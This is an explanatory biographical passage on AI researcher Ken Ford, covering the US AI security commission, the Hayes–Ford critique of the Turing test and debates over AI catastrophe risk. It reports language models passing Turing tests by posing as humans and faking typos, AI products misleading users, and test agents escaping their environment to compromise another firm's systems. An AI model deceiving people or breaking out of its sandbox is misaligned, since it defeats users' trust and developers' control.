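| A public commitment that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons | The US made the commitment in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in 2024 |

The chip measures might have passed anyway. A chip shortage during the pandemic had alarmed both parties, and Congress had authorized subsidies for chip factories two months before the report appeared.

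The commission recommended a long-term research program on human-machine teaming in the national security laboratories. The research would examine how to divide tasks between people and AI systems and how to measure their joint performance. IHMC had been doing similar research for 30 years, but other commissioners also had experience with the subject. Work had made human-machine teaming a centerpiece of Pentagon strategy before the commission existed, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had studied it since the 1990s. The report does not separate the contributions of the 15 commissioners, so it is unclear how much Ford influenced the recommendation.

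The commission's position on autonomous weapons was more controversial. Once switched on, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. The commission thought they could comply with the laws of war if they were properly designed and tested and a human commander authorized their use. It opposed a global ban, mainly because nobody could verify compliance. The difference between a drone that needs a human to approve each strike and one that doesn't may be only a few lines of code, which an inspector would never see. The commissioners also doubted that Russia or China would keep to a ban.

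Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that the report was "shocking and frightening" and could encourage such weapons to spread. Two months later the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Supporters of a treaty accept that verification would be hard but argue that a ban can still stigmatize the weapons and change what armies buy, as the landmine ban did to some extent. The commission's objection is strongest against a treaty that depends on inspections and weaker against rules that hold commanders responsible after an attack, because investigators can examine what a weapon did without reading its code beforehand.

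Other critics objected to the commission's membership. It included senior figures from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, all of which sold or hoped to sell computing services to the government. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while he was chairman. The commission opened its meetings and records to the public only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. A milder form of the objection applies to Ford, because the Defense Department was one of the largest customers of the institute he ran.

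## Work with Patrick Hayes and Clark Glymour, and Ford's views on AI

Ford developed his views on the purpose of AI with his IHMC colleagues Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist, and Clark Glymour, a philosopher. They argued that AI should extend human minds instead of imitating them. Ford later used the same argument against people who feared that AI would end in catastrophe.

### Hayes, Glymour and android epistemology

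Hayes helped found the branch of AI that represents knowledge in formal logic. In 1969 he and John McCarthy described the frame problem, the difficulty of telling a program what an action leaves unchanged. When a robot moves a cup, the cup keeps its color and the door stays where it is. People take this for granted, but a program that reasons in strict logic needs a way to infer it. Ford and Hayes edited a book on the problem in 1991. Hayes was at the University of Illinois in 1995 and later became a senior research scientist at IHMC.

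Glymour held the same post at IHMC alongside a professorship at Carnegie Mellon University. He is known for methods of inferring causes from data when experiments aren't possible. For instance, a weak battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting. The two faults may be unrelated across all cars, but among cars that won't start, those with a good battery are more likely to have an empty tank. This pattern suggests that the faults cause the breakdown rather than the reverse, and Glymour and his colleagues wrote programs that search data for patterns like it.

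Ford, Glymour and Hayes edited the essay collection *Android Epistemology* (1995) and its revised version, *Thinking about Android Epistemology* (2006). Epistemology is the theory of knowledge, and philosophers had mostly confined it to human knowledge. The editors asked what any possible machine could know or believe, and how it should revise its beliefs when it learned something new. One contributor, James Gips, considered which ethical theory a robot could follow, and found practical difficulties both with fixed rules and with calculating consequences.

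### The case against the Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a party game. A judge exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, who both claim to be the woman, and tries to work out which one is. Turing asked whether a machine could do as well as the man. Most researchers later dropped the question of sex and had the judge decide which of two partners was human. Hayes and Ford objected to both versions in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995).

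Their first complaint was that the game is a bad experiment because it is designed to detect nothing. If the judge finds no difference between machine and human, either there was none or the judge asked the wrong questions. Sociolinguists had found, for example, that American women used more color words than men. A judge who knew this could catch a man posing as a woman if he called both crimson and scarlet "red". He could prepare by learning the words, but the judge could then look for another difference, and research into such differences could continue indefinitely.

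Judges also change their standards. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, seemed quite human to some of its first users. In the Loebner competition, a Turing test contest that began in 1991, judges spotted programs by their resemblance to ELIZA. Some also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

The second complaint was that the test is a bad goal because it rewards deception. One program that won the Loebner Prize made deliberate typing errors and corrected them at human speed. Hayes and Ford wrote that researchers who followed Turing would end up making "an artificial con artist". They saw little use for a machine that was just like a person, since there are already plenty of people, and thought the most useful programs were valuable because they were unlike people.

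This was partly a defense of expert systems, the subject of Ford's early research. Critics called these systems "brittle" because they failed outside their specialty. Hayes and Ford replied that nobody holds this against other machines, and looked forward to owning several "useful idiot savants" for jobs like mowing the lawn and preparing taxes. The reply is only partly convincing, because a lawn mower never appears able to do taxes, while a diagnostic program may give a confident answer about a disease it has no rules for.

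Hayes and Ford read Turing as proposing his test as a literal goal for research. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi et al., 2026) describes it as a philosophical thought experiment. If that reading is right, some of Hayes and Ford's criticism does not apply to Turing himself. It still applies to the researchers who adopted his game as a target, including one whose 1993 textbook defined AI as the attempt to build a system that could reliably pass the test.

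### Language models pass the test

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of UC San Diego had nearly 500 people play the game with language models. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time and had five minutes to decide which was the person. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, about as often as the people it played against. A separate replication used 15-minute conversations.

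Hayes and Ford badly misjudged the difficulty of the Turing test. In 1995 they thought that nobody would take researchers seriously if they made passing it an immediate goal, and that computers might never manage human conversation. They were also wrong that the test can register only complete success, since the win rates allow finer comparisons.

The results otherwise support them. The models won only when the researchers told them to play a particular human character. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. Bergen said that the models succeeded by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models". The scores also measure ability poorly. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, but it won 21% of the time and ELIZA won 23%.

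To study the judges, Zhao and colleagues showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories. One answer in each pair came from a person and the other from a model. On a scale where zero means guessing, people's ability to pick out the model's answer fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical program, using features such as punctuation and typing errors, could identify the source of the GPT-5 and human answers about 92% of the time, and GPT-5 scored 2.09 as the judge. People were missing many of the differences that remained in the text. GPT-5 treated typing errors as a sign of a human author, which is the cue the Loebner winner had faked. The judges could not ask questions of their own, so the experiment tests only part of what Hayes and Ford had in mind.

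The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport still defends Turing. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), he argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent. But he agrees that passing a Turing test doesn't settle whether people should accept a machine's answers at face value.

### The lesson from flight

Hayes and Ford drew their alternative to imitation from the history of aviation. They presented it in the "On Computational Wings" section of the 1995 paper and reused the section's title for a 1998 article in *Scientific American Presents*.

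For centuries inventors tried to fly by copying birds. This was reasonable while nobody knew how birds flew, because any feature might be essential. Hayes and Ford argued that progress came when engineers stopped copying birds and worked on separate problems. The Wright brothers worked on lift, stability, steering and power-to-weight ratio one at a time, using devices no bird has, such as launch catapults. Experiments on artificial wings then revealed the principle of the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, and scientists could recognize it in a gull's wing. Hayes and Ford expected AI to explain human thought in a similar way, by finding principles that apply to any thinking system.

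The analogy also explains why Ford dislikes ranking machines against people. Airplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound but can't land on a branch, so an engineer would learn very little by asking whether they have reached "bird level."

Hayes and Ford somewhat overstated the break with nature. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, studied the curved wings of storks, and the Wrights started from his measurements. Language models are harder to fit into the analogy. Developers first train them to predict text that people have written, which is imitation on an enormous scale, and this has produced much more general abilities than expert systems had. Hayes and Ford could reply that imitation is only the method, and they did urge researchers to try any method that worked. But they also expected engineers to build on general principles, and nobody has a theory of language models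 that compares with aerodynamics.

### Cognitive prostheses

Ford called a system that extends a person's thinking or perception a "cognitive prosthesis". In *Cognitive Orthoses* (2015), Ford and his co-authors Hayes, Glymour and James Allen (IHMC's associate director) mostly used "cognitive orthosis" instead, because a prosthesis replaces a missing ability, while an orthosis corrects or strengthens an existing one. They pointed out that eyeglasses, their standard example, improve sight but would never pass a Turing test for being an eye.

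They thought such a device's performance depended above all on how well it fit its user. Some devices can suit almost everyone, while others, like glasses, need to be fitted to the individual. Ford had complained to Astrobiology Magazine in 2004 that his own computer fit him badly. It held almost no information about people, but he had needed to learn a lot about it, including how to type. The 2015 paper describes a particular opportunity in old age, when memory and reasoning often decline.

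Neufeld, Callele and colleagues at the University of Saskatchewan used Ford and Hayes's idea to build a small working tool for finding edges in images, described in *A contribution to the theory and practice of cognitive prostheses*. The tool divides the work between a program, which can quickly locate sharp changes in brightness, and a person, who is usually better at judging which of them outline an object and which are only shadows. IHMC's cockpit display, OZ, applied the same principle to flying. Pilots normally read their instruments one after another, but OZ combined the readings into a single pattern that they could take in partly through peripheral vision.

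The category is very broad. Ford and colleagues counted writing and the abacus as earlier examples, and predicted that computers would become people's "amplifiers and teammates". Unlike a pair of glasses, a teammate can act without its partner's attention.

### Ford on fears of catastrophe

In 1995, Hayes and Ford addressed the danger of superintelligence in a footnote. They thought the worry came from imagining a machine with superhuman political ambition and a human weakness for temptation. They conceded that building such a machine might be unwise, but argued that nothing in AI required it.

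Ford expressed a similar view in 2004, when Astrobiology Magazine asked him whether future robots would be housemates, slaves or entertainers. He answered that these were all roles for people. He expected machines to blend into their surroundings, and imagined a kitchen that could display a recipe on request or call the cook when the roast needed basting. He described this kitchen as "amazingly smart" but "still a kitchen."

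By 2015 the danger of AI had become a public issue, and Ford and colleagues complained that critics had gone from calling AI impossible to calling it humanity's greatest danger within about a decade. They also suggested that the trouble with fictional machines such as HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was often that they were "too human" rather than too intelligent.

The complaint about critics doesn't fit some of them well. *AI Magazine* (Vol. 36, No. 4, 2015) printed the editorial directly after an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial". The letter came from a group that included Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. They had never thought AI impossible. The worry wasn't new either, since Turing had said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage.

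Ford told Tulane University's magazine in March 2017 that some AI researchers were trying to build machines that behaved exactly like people, and that IHMC was "a reaction to that". He wanted to replace the word "artificial", which implied something fake, with "enhanced", "augmented" or "amplified".

His position had hardened by the time he gave public lectures in Ocala and Pensacola in January 2018. In *ai: amplifying intelligence*, a magazine preview, he called the claim that people should fear their machines so weak that it was "semi-humorous". He said nobody was trying to create a stand-alone reasoning machine with human traits like those in films. This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Tulane's magazine less than a year before. DeepMind and OpenAI had also already declared general intelligence their aim, though they might have denied wanting to give machines those human traits.

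The lectures were partly an answer to Elon Musk, who had urged US governors to regulate AI before robots started killing people in the street. According to IHMC's announcement, *Video of Ken Ford’s lecture on AI now available*, Ford compared the controversy with earlier fears of flight. He and his co-authors had made the same comparison in 2015, recalling that authors in the 1920s wanted an international ban on heavier-than-air flight and that lobbyists pressed governments for one.

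The history of aviation is less reassuring than Ford suggests. In the 1920s and 1930s, many people feared that aircraft would bomb cities, and in the Second World War bombers killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Passenger flight did become very safe, but under strict licensing and compulsory accident investigation, so a supporter of AI regulation could use the same parallel.

Ford returned to the subject in three STEM-Talk episodes between August and October 2026, answering listeners' questions. One listener asked about an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Others wanted to know what Ford would do as the government's "AI czar" and whether to believe company heads who called for slower development. The published notes list these questions without his answers, so they are no evidence that he has changed his mind. They do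 record that he had earlier objected to calling a language model's errors "hallucinations". Since stepping down as IHMC's chief executive, he has also discussed how often AI products mislead their users, according to the podcast description Your Brain Explained's *Will AI Products Save Humanity or Destroy It?*

### Machines that act alone

The most serious reply to Ford is that many AI systems no longer resemble glasses. A computer scientist who listens to STEM-Talk described a typical AI agent as a program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, sends the result back to the model and repeats the process. A person may set the task and see nothing more until the end. The flight analogy also fails here, because an ordinary airplane does not pursue a goal by finding new ways around obstacles.

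Such a system could be dangerous simply by being indifferent to people, without ambition or malice. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that powerful machines could kill people as a side effect of using the world's resources for their own ends. This point directly answers the 1995 footnote, as well as the remark about HAL. If being "too human" were the danger, models that learn from human writing and can pass for people would offer little reassurance.

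In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised another company's systems. This supports part of the reply, because it is good evidence that agents can act well beyond what their developers intended. It is much weaker evidence for extinction, which would require far more capable systems and the failure of every attempt to stop them.

In 2004, Ford told Astrobiology Magazine that robots could be "adjustably autonomous". People would set the main tasks and leave the details to the robot, which would report back when it needed help or found something interesting. He also said that smart weapons were already goal-directed flying machines. So he did not think that every machine needed a person guiding each step. The AI commission he later joined took a similar view of autonomous weapons.

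Adjustable autonomy is a sensible way to run a robot that is less capable than its supervisor. It depends on the robot asking for help at the right moments and on people being able to overrule it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Clearer Thinking that he doubts anyone could control a true superintelligence, because its abilities would exceed ours by too much. Ford has not published a reply to that argument.

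The two sides disagree less about what to build. Aguirre has campaigned for powerful AI tools that leave people in charge, which is close to what Ford has wanted since the 1990s. But Ford is recommending cognitive prostheses, and his recommendation is no assurance about companies that choose to build something else.

### Recognition from other scientists

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research, elected Ford a fellow in 2000. Its citation, which STEM-Talk quotes, credits him with "exploring and explaining foundational issues" and with setting up large research programs and institutions. It does not mention any particular program or technical result.

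AAAI gave Ford its Robert S. Engelmore Memorial Award, which recognizes service to the society and contributions to applied AI, in 2008 and its Distinguished Service Award in 2015. He also served as editor-in-chief of AAAI's book imprint, which published *Android Epistemology*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science also elected him a fellow in 2015.
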